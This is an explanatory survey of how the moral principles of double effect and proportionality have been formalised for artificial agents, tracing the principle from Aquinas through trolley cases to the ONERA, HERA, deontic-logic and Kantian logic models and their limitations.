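# Double effect and proportionality as computable concepts for artificial agents

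## The two principles and what it takes to compute them

Double effect is the principle in moral philosophy that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end or for its own sake. Proportionality is the requirement that a harm not be too great for the good it accompanies. It is one of the conditions of double effect, and lawyers and writers on war also use it on its own.

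The usual illustration of double effect, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians so that their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of people, many people judge terror bombing wrong and tactical bombing permissible. Double effect supports this judgment on the grounds that only the terror bomber needs the deaths to achieve his goal.

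Theologians and philosophers wrote the principle in ordinary language, for readers who would use their own judgement in each case. To apply it, a program needs definitions of words such as "means", "intend" and "proportionate" that it can evaluate from a description of the situation.

### From Aquinas to the four conditions

The principle of double effect goes back to a question about self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Thomas Aquinas disagreed in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, arguing that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. In his example, a man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life but does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that the defence becomes unlawful if the man uses more violence than he needs. In a 2022 historical overview in Health Care Ethics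 USA, Peter Cataldo finds that this account already contains three components of the later principle, namely the intention, the nature of the act, and proportion.

Scholars have long disputed whether Aquinas meant the modern principle. Mangan's *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) traces the dispute to the verb "intend". If it covers only a person's ultimate end, then Aquinas lets the defender kill as a means of saving himself, which the modern principle forbids. If it also covers means, the passage states the modern principle. Mangan prefers the wider sense, partly because Aquinas allows a public official to intend a criminal's death for the common good, and there the death is plainly a means. Anyone who writes the principle as a formula must also decide whether "intend" covers means.

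Cardinal Cajetan took the wider reading early in the sixteenth century. A hundred years later moral theologians commonly applied the principle to particular problems, among them the killing of innocent people in war, but they still treated each problem separately. A treatise of 1647 by the Salmanticenses, Carmelite theologians at Salamanca, amounted to a general account, and Jean-Pierre Gury's manual of 1850 gave the principle its modern shape. In Mangan's version a person may licitly perform an action with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

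1. The action in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Some versions of double effect include further conditions. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents must also accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. To apply conditions like these, a program would have to compare an action with whatever else the agent could have done.

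### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known test cases descend from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot compares the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet people who accept without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man are appalled by the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.

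Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, developed the tram example into the two cases that later writers use. In the switch case, a bystander sees a trolley heading for five people and can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track beside a very fat man and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. The New Statesman (2025) notes that recent retellings give the man a heavy backpack instead. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch. Everybody she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong.

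The first of the four conditions is that the act be good or morally indifferent in itself. Throwing a switch is indifferent, but pushing a man off a bridge looks worse even apart from its effects, and Thomson held that a shove infringes one of his rights even if it does him no harm.

Intention is harder, because both bystanders want to save five people and neither wants anyone dead for its own sake. Their intentions differ only if intending an end includes intending the means to it. Foot illustrates this by supposing that the man on the side track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. The driver does not then get off and kill him with a crowbar, since the death was never part of his plan. But if the judge's victim proves hard to hang, the judge must see to it that he dies some other way, because the judge's plan depends on his death.

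For the condition on means, Thomson offers a rough test, which she herself thought too simple: would the agent still be able to save the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand? With the switch, yes. On the footbridge nothing would be left to stop the trolley. (One could reply that the pusher needs only the man's body on the track and not his death, which is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of closeness.)

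The remaining condition, proportion, is the same in both cases, since each sets one death against five lives. A formula that only compares harm with good therefore cannot distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case, and the difference has to come from the other conditions.

This does not prove that double effect is the right explanation. Foot herself came to prefer a different one, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. Her driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure the fewest, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others. Thomson's bystander is a problem for this account because he injures nobody by standing still and yet, it seems, may throw the switch. By 2008 Thomson had changed her mind about whether he may, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A formula that returns the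 popular verdict on both cases therefore reproduces a common pattern of judgement that is still disputed.

### Permission and proportion

Double effect permits actions but does not require them. Mangan's conditions specify when a person "may licitly" act, and Foot defines the doctrine as a thesis about what is "sometimes permissible". Thomson found the same distinction when she asked people about the tram driver. Everybody said that he may turn, but they disagreed about whether he must. A bystander who leaves the switch alone does not violate the principle, even if throwing it would meet all four conditions. Any obligation to act has to come from elsewhere, such as a duty to rescue. Some Catholic philosophers think the principle permits less. Elizabeth Anscombe, who held an absolute version of it, denied that it permits diverting the trolley.

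People use the word "proportionate" for three different comparisons. Within double effect, it compares a harm with the accompanying good, as when one death accompanies the rescue of five. In self-defence, it compares a response with an attack, which is closer to what Aquinas had in mind when he ruled out more violence than the defence requires. In constitutional law, it compares a public measure with the right it restricts, and courts have their own staged tests for this. An act can be proportionate in one sense but not in another. Cajetan thought that a man may defend his goods against a thief with force that will kill the thief, if nothing else will save them. Such force is no more than the defence requires, but it does a great deal of harm to protect property. Mangan remarks that Cajetan's view needs further distinctions.

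### Definitions that a program can evaluate

Mangan warned that double effect is no "mathematical formula", and that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions. The Salmanticenses had already listed the factors that make a graver reason necessary (a greater evil, a closer cause, a more certain result, fewer ways of stopping the evil afterwards) and concluded that more specific general rules were impossible. Anyone formalising double effect has to answer these objections.

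A formalisation defines a concept in a language with fixed rules, so that a program can compute whether the concept applies. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, describe this as choosing the smallest set of concepts that ethical reasoning needs, building a language on them, removing the ambiguities of ordinary speech, and making hidden assumptions explicit. The resulting definition is generic, so it can be written once and applied to any situation described in the right vocabulary.

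The description of the footbridge case contains two facts, whether the man is alive and whether the five are alive. It also contains two decisions, to push or to do nothing, and the outcome of each. Finally, it records that the man's death is a way to save the five. A program can then check the conditions one by one. For the decision to push, it returns "unacceptable" because a harm is the means to a good, and it can name the harm and the good. Somebody can use the same definition to judge a drone or a hospital robot by writing a new description.

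A device can instead be given a list of rules specific to it. A car might have one rule to drive at least 80 km/h on a motorway and another not to exceed 30 km/h on black ice. These conflict on an icy motorway, and a further rule can rank them. But a ranking of traffic rules is no use to a hospital robot, and the ONERA researchers doubt that any ranking settles a true dilemma, in which every available decision overrides some principle. They also point out that such systems assume there is a rule for every situation.

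Learning from examples avoids having to write the rules, but a machine that learns ethics from people may also learn their misconduct. Bonnemains and colleagues also doubt that general laws drawn from past cases will fit dilemmas, because dilemmas depend so much on context. Some systems combine methods. MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical decisions, starts with three duties (respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harming the patient, promote the patient's welfare) and learns from earlier cases which duty matters more when they conflict.

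This survey of methods dates from before large language models, which can give a verdict on a trolley case and a fluent reason for it, though the reason may not correspond to whatever produced the verdict. With a formal definition, the condition that failed both causes the verdict and explains it. Learning could still play a part, because a definition of proportionality needs a ranking of harms and goods as input, and the ONERA researchers allow that a machine could learn some of these rankings.

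### The ONERA project

The first version of the ONERA model appeared in 2016. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier present it in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* as a step towards an "authority-sharing manager", a system that would divide decisions between a robot and its human operator when ethical issues arise. The robot would judge each possible decision under several ethical theories, including double effect, and explain its judgement. In the 2018 account, it could also give the operator arguments for and against each decision, including some from theories the operator might not have considered. The researchers are wary of the claim that a machine could be "more ethical" than a person, because such a comparison requires a single scale for all ethical considerations.

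They hope that turning philosophical definitions into generic concepts will remove ambiguities from dialogue between people and robots, and among people. In the same conclusion they concede that ethics is not universal and that "it is impossible to reason on fixed preferences and calculus". Context matters, as do the agent's values and priorities, some of which may depend on what they call social acceptance, or what a society regards as good, bad or tolerable. The hope and the concession are compatible if a definition is kept separate from its inputs, since two people can agree on when a harm counts as a means and still disagree about which facts are harms.

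Making double effect precise enough to program also forces choices that a reader of Mangan's four conditions could easily overlook, such as whether to treat inaction as a decision with good and bad effects of its own. The 2016 model treats it this way and applies the same conditions to it. In the switch case, the model classifies throwing the switch as acceptable and doing nothing as unacceptable, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. The agent is therefore required to throw the switch, not just permitted to. In the footbridge case, pushing the man is unacceptable, and so is doing nothing, for the same reason as in the switch case. This leaves the agent with no acceptable decision, whereas on the ordinary reading double effect just tells the bystander not to push.

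Computing double effect requires defining the act, the means, the intention and the proportion of harm to good. Defining the act involves specifying whether it is good, indifferent or bad in itself, and under which description. The means condition concerns whether the harm brings about the good or merely occurs beside it. The intention consists of the effects the agent aims at. Bonnemains and colleagues leave intention out and assume that their agent never wishes for a harm, and some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that intention bears on permissibility in the way the principle claims. To judge proportion, a program needs a ranking of harms against goods, and somebody has to decide whose ranking it will use.

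## Describing the situation and the act to a machine

Before a program can apply double effect, someone has to describe, in terms the program can process, what may be true or false, what the agent can decide, and what would follow from each decision. Bonnemains and colleagues devised a small vocabulary for this, which leaves much for the person writing the description to decide.

### The ONERA vocabulary

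A *world state* is a list of facts. A *fact* is a variable about one item (a person, a group, an object) that has two opposed values, such as five people alive or those five people dead. The researchers mark the second value with a small circle over the symbol. The circle can mean the opposite of the first value (loss rather than gain) or only its negation (no gain rather than gain), so whoever describes a situation has to define both values of every fact.

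A *decision* is the agent's choice to do something, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. An *event* is something that happens in the world and may change it. The function Event takes a decision and returns the resulting event. The function Consequence takes that event and the current world state and returns a new world state, called the *effect*. An effect contains the same facts as the previous state, but their values can differ.

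Two further functions each take an effect and return some of its facts. Positive returns the facts that the agent regards as beneficial, and Negative returns those it regards as undesirable. No fact can belong to both sets, so if a fact is good in one respect and bad in another, the modeller has to put it in one set, leave it out of both, or split it into two facts.

Finally, Judgement takes a decision and the initial world state and returns one of three verdicts under a given ethical theory. A decision is *acceptable* if it violates none of the theory's principles and *unacceptable* if it violates some of them. It is *undetermined* if the program cannot compute which of these holds, as when a theory that compares outcomes has no ranking between human lives and a factory. For double effect, Bonnemains and colleagues reduce Mangan's four conditions to three rules by merging the two on intention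 and means into a single rule that no negative fact may be an end or a means. Their formula states only that a decision is acceptable if it meets all three rules, but the general definition of the verdicts implies that a decision is unacceptable if it breaks one.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows every possible decision and all the effects of each, and that one human life is exactly equal to another. To keep the list of facts short, the researchers include only those whose values change as a result of the agent's decision. This sensibly excludes the colour of the trolley, but it would also exclude whether the man on the footbridge had agreed to be pushed, since his consent is the same whatever the agent decides.

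### The footbridge case

At the start both the man and the five are alive. The ONERA encoding of the two decisions is as follows.

| | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The trolley hits the man | The trolley hits the five |
| Effect | Man dead, five alive | Man alive, five dead |
| Positive facts | Five alive | Man alive |
| Negative facts | Man dead | Five dead |

This is enough for a theory based only on outcomes. Double effect needs more information, which the researchers add by hand. They class pushing as bad and doing nothing as neutral. They also state that the man's death is a means of saving the five, and that his death is proportional to their survival but five deaths are not proportional to his survival.

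The statement about means has to be separate because it cannot be derived from Event and Consequence. Bonnemains and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a function from events to effects does not distinguish an event that causes something from one that prevents what would otherwise have happened. The same limitation explains why the man's being alive counts in the right-hand column as a positive fact of doing nothing, even though he was alive at the start and nobody was threatening him. Consequence returns the whole state and does not mark what changed.

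Another modeller could choose different facts. Later in the 2018 article, the researchers add a third fact, whether the agent becomes a murderer, which is negative if the agent pushes and positive if it does not.

### The drone dilemma

The ONERA group designed its own test case to involve more than a count of lives. In a war, a drone is sent to destroy an automated missile launcher that, according to intelligence, is going to target an ammunition factory of great strategic value to the drone's side. Before the drone can destroy the launcher, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which will save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the launcher free to attack the factory. Or it can destroy the launcher, but then the missile will hit the shed and harm people.

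| Fact | Initial value | Interpose itself | Pursue goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Safe | Safe (positive) | Harmed (negative) |
| Drone | Undamaged | Destroyed (negative) | Undamaged (positive) |
| Goal | Not reached | Not reached (negative) | Reached (positive) |
| Factory | Undamaged | Threatened (negative) | Undamaged (positive) |

The first decision leads to the event "the missile destroys the drone", and the second leads to the event "the drone destroys the launcher".

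Two of the four facts fit their definition badly. A threatened factory may still be undamaged, so the two values are not really opposites. The goal is "not reached" both at the start, when the drone can still reach it, and after the drone has sacrificed itself, when it no longer can. Bonnemains and colleagues notice this and suggest a third value, "compromised". They think that their functions could handle it and that the main change would be to the circle notation.

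The second decision has a less visible problem. The harm to the civilians comes from a missile already in flight, which the drone lets through, not from the destruction of the launcher. The researchers describe it this way in prose, but their formula allows only one event per decision, so it leaves out the missile's arrival and treats the harm to the civilians as an effect of attacking the launcher. The formula therefore represents harm that the drone causes and harm that it fails to prevent in the same way.

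### Doing nothing

The ONERA researchers' model uses decisions as its basic unit, whereas most of the systems they reviewed use actions. They chose decisions because their agent acts in a world that contains other agents and changes even when the agent does nothing. A program that reasons only about its own actions has trouble representing the choice to let somebody else act or not to intervene. In their model, inaction is a decision like any other, with its own event and effect.

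In the switch case, inaction is impermissible under the model only because it fails the proportionality condition. Doing nothing is neutral in itself, and the five deaths are not a means of keeping the one person alive. This result requires counting the one person's continued survival as a positive effect. If Positive contained only improvements on the initial state, doing nothing would have a bad effect and no good one, and it would be unclear whether a principle about double effects applied to it.

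Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel handle the same case differently in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. HERA is a software library that lets a robot assess its options under several ethical principles, including double effect. Its description of the switch case has one variable for throwing the switch and another for refraining. It also has two structural equations, which are rules that calculate one variable from the variables that influence it. Under these equations, the one person dies if the agent throws the switch, and the five die if the agent does not throw it. The variable for refraining appears in neither equation. Refraining therefore has no direct consequences, and the researchers enter "N/A" (not applicable) in their table of verdicts. They explain that, in their model, refraining never directly causes harm, though it may let harm happen.

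They are not consistent about this. Elsewhere in the same article, they write that double effect permits refraining from throwing the switch. Their formal definition, taken literally, would forbid refraining, because it requires the agent to intend some good consequence of its action and refraining has none. "Not applicable" is a sensible way to avoid this result, but the modellers chose it, and it does not follow from the formula.

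This answer also best fits a principle that only permits acts and leaves any duty to save the five to come from elsewhere. HERA can represent the permission and the duty separately. When Lindner and colleagues apply a utilitarian principle to the same description, throwing the switch scores +4 and refraining scores −4, so the utilitarian principle forbids refraining. The ONERA rule instead combines a permission to divert the trolley with something like a duty of rescue under the name of double effect.

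HERA's convention also has drawbacks. Suppose that the bystander leaves the switch alone because he wants the five dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the distinction between causing and allowing harm with the distinction between intending and merely foreseeing it. This case shows that they differ, because the bystander only allows the deaths but still intends them. An assessment that does not apply to inaction will not detect that intention.

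It is also not always obvious which option counts as refraining. If somebody encoded the drone dilemma in HERA's style, the equation for the civilians would presumably state that they are harmed if the drone does not interpose itself. Attacking the launcher would then not be a but-for cause of the harm (something without which it would not have occurred), so the assessment of the attack would not include that harm. ONERA's treatment at least takes the civilians into account. It represents double effect less well, but an operator may well want a verdict on every option open to the drone, including letting something happen.

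Other systems count omissions as causes. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, represents an omission as the negation of a statement that an agent does something, and allows the negated statement to cause outcomes just as the plain one can. His reason is that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally, although he acknowledges that philosophers still dispute whether omissions are causes. *AUDITA* (2026), on auditing harm in systems of autonomous agents, uses a causal model with variables for the absence of an act, indexed by duty, so the modeller has to list everyone's duties. On this approach, a signalman whose job is to work the switch could cause the five deaths by leaving it alone, while a passer-by with no special duty to the five would not, or not in the same way.

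What counts as inaction also depends on what would happen by default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for the agent's instruction to put the deer down. In the other, the friend will do it unless the agent stops him. Doing nothing prolongs the deer's suffering in the first version and ends it in the second, so anyone who chooses to do nothing both times is favouring inaction itself, not either outcome. The researchers put 218 such pairs to eight language models, all small or now dated. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction twice ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average was 30 per cent on the selected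 pairs and 17 per cent on a random sample from the whole pool.

A change of default affects the two formal models differently. ONERA's proportionality rule compares the facts in each effect, so changing the default can change its verdict on doing nothing. HERA returns "not applicable" in both versions of the story, and what its robot may let happen to the deer depends on what the friend was going to do anyway.

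### The act in itself

The ONERA model checks the first condition of double effect with a function called DecisionNature, which rates a decision as bad, neutral or good. The rating must be at least neutral. The 2016 version had a fourth value, "undetermined", for lack of information. The 2018 version removed it, so somebody has to put every decision into one of the three classes.

Bonnemains and colleagues class throwing the switch as neutral, pushing the man as bad, and both of the drone's decisions as good. They do not explain how the function assigns these values. This omission makes little difference to the double-effect verdicts in their own cases, because pushing the man, the only decision that fails the first rule, also fails the rule on means.

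Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They assume a hierarchy that runs from forbidden through neutral to obligatory, and they require the action to be neutral or higher. Formally, the program must be unable to prove from its background knowledge that the agent ought not to perform the action in the given situation, so an action that the background knowledge does not cover passes. Their printed formula contains one more negation than their explanation. A program that applied the formula as printed would reject exactly those actions it can prove are not forbidden, though a reader who knows the condition's purpose will easily correct the slip.

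In HERA, an act meets the first condition if its own utility, apart from its consequences, is zero or more. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a care robot that tells the elderly Mr Smith that the robot will go to the junkyard unless he starts to exercise. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises, and becomes healthier. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself gives the act a utility of −1, so it fails the first condition. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong because of the false beliefs it produces gives the −1 to Mr Smith's false belief. The act then passes the first condition but fails a later one, because it uses a bad consequence as a means to his health. The lie is impermissible in both models, but the robot would explain why differently. If the false belief had been only a by-product, the two modellers could have reached opposite verdicts.

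The class, the prohibition and the number are all inputs. None of the three programs can derive that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong. Somebody who already knows this has to enter it, and what they enter depends on how they describe the act. The ONERA researchers give killing as an example of a bad decision. Throwing the switch kills one person, so a modeller could truthfully enter it as "kill one person", and the program would then forbid the act that double effect is best known for permitting. If the modeller enters it as "move the switch", it is neutral. The description has to leave out the effects that the other conditions will assess, or the harm is counted twice, but nothing in the formalism determines where the act stops and its effects begin.

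Context makes the difficulty worse. Bonnemains and colleagues observe that people are likely to judge denouncing a criminal differently from denouncing someone in 1945. They do not elaborate, but in that year a person might have betrayed a fugitive to the Gestapo or reported a collaborator to the authorities after liberation. Both acts involve giving a name to an official. DecisionNature takes only the decision as input, not the world state, so the year, the regime and the likely fate of the person denounced can affect the result only if the modeller writes them into the decision. The modeller therefore has to split "report someone" into two or more decisions with different classes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's operator for obligation does refer to the situation, which gives context a place in the formula, but somebody still has to write down which obligations hold in which situations.

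Inaction is even harder to classify. The ONERA researchers ask whether an agent that witnesses one person lying to another does something bad by not reacting, and they leave the question open.

### Deriving the class from a Kantian test

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic is an attempt to compute the moral status of an act without a list of forbidden acts. It formalises the first version of Kant's categorical imperative, which permits people to act only on maxims, or principles of action, that they could also will everyone to follow. (*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) covers another version, on treating people as ends.) Olson gives a maxim the form "I will do this action for this purpose", so his program assesses an act together with its aim.

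Philosophers disagree about what it means for a maxim to fail Kant's test. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, for whom a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on it. His main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a false promise to repay. The program first generalises the maxim by replacing Karli with everyone and Jan with someone: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. It then supposes that Karli wills this law and also wills to act on her own maxim, and it looks for a contradiction. To find one, it needs three background facts:

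1. Somebody else also wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The first fact and the universal law together imply that somebody makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises (third fact), so a promise no longer gets anyone the money (second fact). Karli has therefore willed a world in which her promise does not work. But acting on a maxim means taking the action to be a cause of the purpose, so she has also willed that her promise does work. The maxim is impermissible because these contradict each other.

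As Olson intended, none of the three facts is a moral statement. But the third is false, because people do make false promises and others still lend. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to represent this.

The result also depends on the program having the right facts. In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible precisely when no contradiction follows. Without the three facts about promising, no contradiction follows, and the program permits the false promise. Missing facts would therefore make the program more lenient, even though Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible if the program cannot prove it permissible.

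In another proof, Olson tests a maxim of omission, which is that Karli will never help others, so as to have time for leisure. The background facts are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without some help from others. If nobody helped anyone, Karli would not be alive to will anything, so the maxim fails, and Olson derives a duty to help somebody at some point. The formula for this duty is peculiar because it keeps the original maxim's purpose. Strictly speaking, Karli must help someone in order to have time for leisure.

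Because a maxim includes a purpose, the logic can distinguish acts that look alike. Olson compares two cases. In one, Karli murders Jan with a knife to get a job. In the other, Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. If every surgeon did this, it would still save lives, so the surgeon's maxim passes. But cutting into unwilling patients could also save their lives, and the test as it stands would not rule that out.

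The result again depends on how the modeller describes the act. If they enter the murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true, the maxim may come out permissible. Olson calls this a serious limitation and accepts that finding the proper description probably still takes moral judgement. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) had formalised the same test with maxims that contain the act, the circumstances and the goal, so a maxim about denouncing someone could mention 1945. Olson leaves circumstances out for now, because people could tailor them until the maxim passed.

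The logic could not directly replace DecisionNature, because it classifies pushing a man only when the act is paired with a purpose. If the purpose is to save five people, the maxim seems to pass, because the trolleys would still stop if everyone in that position pushed somebody. To get the answer that the ONERA researchers entered by hand, a modeller would have to add another fact about the world, perhaps that people would soon learn to keep off footbridges.

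## Telling a harmful means from a side effect

A program can forbid pushing a man off a footbridge to save five other people without classing the push as bad in itself, if it can determine that his death is a means of saving them. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) use this approach in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*. They hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong apart from its effects, so their program has to forbid the push because it uses the man's death as a means.

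Several groups have proposed formal tests for whether a harm is a means or a side effect. The tests give the expected answers in the switch and footbridge cases if the modeller describes those cases in the expected way. On harder cases, different tests give different answers, and a single test can give opposite answers for two descriptions of the same event.

### The ONERA rule on means

Bonnemains and colleagues write p ⊢ Fq when fact p is a way to obtain fact q. F is the "eventually" operator of linear temporal logic, a logic for describing how a system develops over time. The whole expression means that the occurrence of p induces the occurrence of q, sooner or later, in all possible futures. Buying candy, for example, induces possessing it. A decision whose effect is s passes the rule if

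∀fₙ ∈ Negative(s), ∄fₚ ∈ Positive(s): fₙ ⊢ Ffₚ

No negative fact in the effect may induce a positive fact in the same effect. Pushing the man off the footbridge breaks this rule, but throwing the switch does not, because the researchers state that the one person's death induces nothing positive.

Two examples in the 2016 article show why a temporal operator is needed. Unplugging a computer turns it off, which Bonnemains and colleagues call a causal deduction. Erasing a file on the boss's computer gets the culprit fired, which they call a temporal deduction. The firing comes later, and presumably only after the boss has found out and made a decision. "Eventually" sets no limit on the delay, so the notation covers both links. It can also cover a case like the terror bomber's, where civilian deaths lead to surrender only after some time and through other people's choices, a link that a test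 limited to immediate physical causes would miss.

But the rule's causal content lies entirely in the word "induces", which the model does not define. Temporal logic cannot supply a definition, because in that logic "eventually q" is already true if q is true now, and the five are alive when the one person on the side track dies. If p ⊢ Fq meant only that q holds at some point from p onwards, throwing the switch would break the rule just as pushing does. The researchers avoid this result by entering the causal links by hand, so their formula checks a list of links that somebody has already judged to be causal.

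### Removing the entities in the harm

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord try to compute the relation instead. They treat a harm as a mere side effect if the good would still come about with the entities involved in the harm removed, and as a means otherwise. This is close to Thomson's rough test, in which the one person vanishes just beforehand.

Their program describes a situation as a set of statements, Γ, in a logic of events, beliefs and obligations. To find out whether a harm f is a means to a good g, it takes three steps:

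1. It collects the names that occur in f. They write this set as ⊙(f). For "the man is dead", the set contains the man.
2. It keeps only the statements in Γ that contain none of those names. They write the result as ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)).
3. It checks whether g, which followed from the full description, now fails. The good must also hold at a later time than the harm.

In the footbridge case, deleting every statement about the man also deletes the push, so nothing stops the trolley and the five die. His death is therefore a means. In the switch case, the trolley is still diverted and the five still survive after the person on the side track is deleted, so that person's death is a side effect.

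The formula in the article does not match this description. Its last step reads

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

where t₂ is the later time. Since ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is already the description without the man, subtracting it from Γ leaves only the statements that do mention him. A program that applied the formula as printed would forget the trolley's course towards the five and remember the man. The prose and the examples make the intention clear, and deleting the subtraction repairs the formula:

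⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

The test also assumes that every object has only one name. If a description called the same person "the man" in one statement and "the bystander" in another, deleting the statements about "the man" would leave those about "the bystander". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a longer definition for such cases, which also deletes statements containing any other name that provably refers to the same object.

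A more serious difficulty is that the test removes the whole person rather than only the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the intuition behind it fails when the harm and the good involve the same object. Suppose a drug relieves a patient's pain and makes her drowsy. If the program deletes every statement about the patient, her relief disappears too (assuming that a fact does not hold when nothing brings it about). The test then counts the drowsiness as a means to the relief, although the drowsiness contributes nothing to it. The researchers call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt that is good enough to simulate the standard experiments.

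### Structural equations and the but-for test

HERA, the robot ethics library, tests whether a harm is a means by removing only the harm from its model of the situation. Lindner and colleagues call this a *causal agency model*. It contains true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, a structural equation for each consequence, the agent's intentions, and a utility for each action and consequence. It also lists the options, each consisting of exactly one action. Variables cannot influence each other in a loop, so the program can calculate the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on actions.

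An event y is an actual but-for cause of φ, in model M when the agent chooses option w, if

M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M_{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

The left-hand part requires that y and φ both occur. For the right-hand part, the program forces y to be false, whatever its equation implies, and checks whether φ also becomes false. The printed definition of forcing seems to leave all other variables at their old values, in which case nothing would cause anything else. The worked examples make sense only if the program recalculates the variables that depend on y.

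HERA's condition on means forbids an action if any consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of a consequence with positive utility. If the program removes Mr Smith's false belief about the junkyard, he loses his motivation to exercise and stays unhealthy, so the belief is a means to his health.

In the switch case, suppose the agent throws the switch and the program then sets the one person's death to false. The five are still safe because their equation depends only on the switch, so the death is a side effect.

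Lindner and colleagues do not encode the footbridge case, but a simple version needs just two equations:

- man dies := push
- five die := not (man dies)

If the program sets the man's death to false after a push, the five die, so his death is a means to saving them and HERA forbids the push. HERA also correctly treats drowsiness as a side effect in the drug case, because relief and drowsiness each depend on the drug and neither depends on the other.

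*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* restates the test with background variables for circumstances the agent does not control. It also lets the program run the test on an already altered model, so it can look for causes in hypothetical situations.

### The overloaded boat

HERA's most revealing example is about an overloaded boat that is going to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, he will drown, but the boat will stay afloat and the other three will live. If the crew does nothing, all four will drown.

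| Consequence | Equation | Throw him | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat sinks | not thrown | False | True |
| Biggest person dies | thrown, or boat sinks | True | True |
| Other three die | boat sinks | False | True |

HERA's version of double effect permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues admit that this seems to violate the condition on means, but explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. If the program sets the throw to false, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway.

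This explanation has some appeal, since the man loses nothing he would otherwise have kept, except a little time. HERA can express this idea directly through a Pareto principle, which forbids an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none. The principle permits throwing the man and forbids refraining.

However, this explains his death poorly. He drowned because the crew threw him into the sea. But-for tests generally fail when a second cause would have produced the same result. Lindner and colleagues mention that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has developed definitions of causation that go beyond the but-for test, but they consider these definitions irrelevant to their article. Such a definition would matter in the boat case, because Halpern's approach allows the program to hold other variables at their actual values during the test. If the program keeps the boat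 afloat and removes the throw, the man lives, so the throw caused his death.

Correcting this would not change the verdict, because HERA's condition on means tests whether the man's death caused something good, not what caused his death. If the program sets his death to false but leaves the throw in place, the boat is still lighter and the three still live. His death is therefore not a means of saving them, and this would hold even if he had not been going to drown.

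Suppose the man has a one-person life raft that would save him if the boat sank, but the crew throws him overboard without it. The equation for his death is now "thrown". The throw is a but-for cause of his death under any definition, but the boat's safety still depends on the throw and not on the death. His death therefore counts as a side effect again, and three lives outweigh one death in HERA's utility sum, so the program permits the crew to throw him overboard even though he would otherwise have survived.

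The removal test may do no better. If the program calculates the boat's load from a list of passengers, deleting the biggest person leaves a boat that is not overloaded. The other three then live without anyone being thrown overboard, so this test also classifies his death as a side effect. Deleting a person shows whether the rescuers need him, as they need the man on the footbridge, but it does not work when he is an obstacle they want out of the way.

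### Logic programs with and without counterfactuals

HERA's test is counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened if the harm had not occurred. Berreby and colleagues instead trace the chain of events that did occur. They use the event calculus, a logic for representing which events make facts true or false, and add "automatic events", which happen as soon as their preconditions hold, without any action by the agent. Their description of the world contains no moral terms. They apply ethical rules to it in a separate layer, so the same description can be used with several ethical principles.

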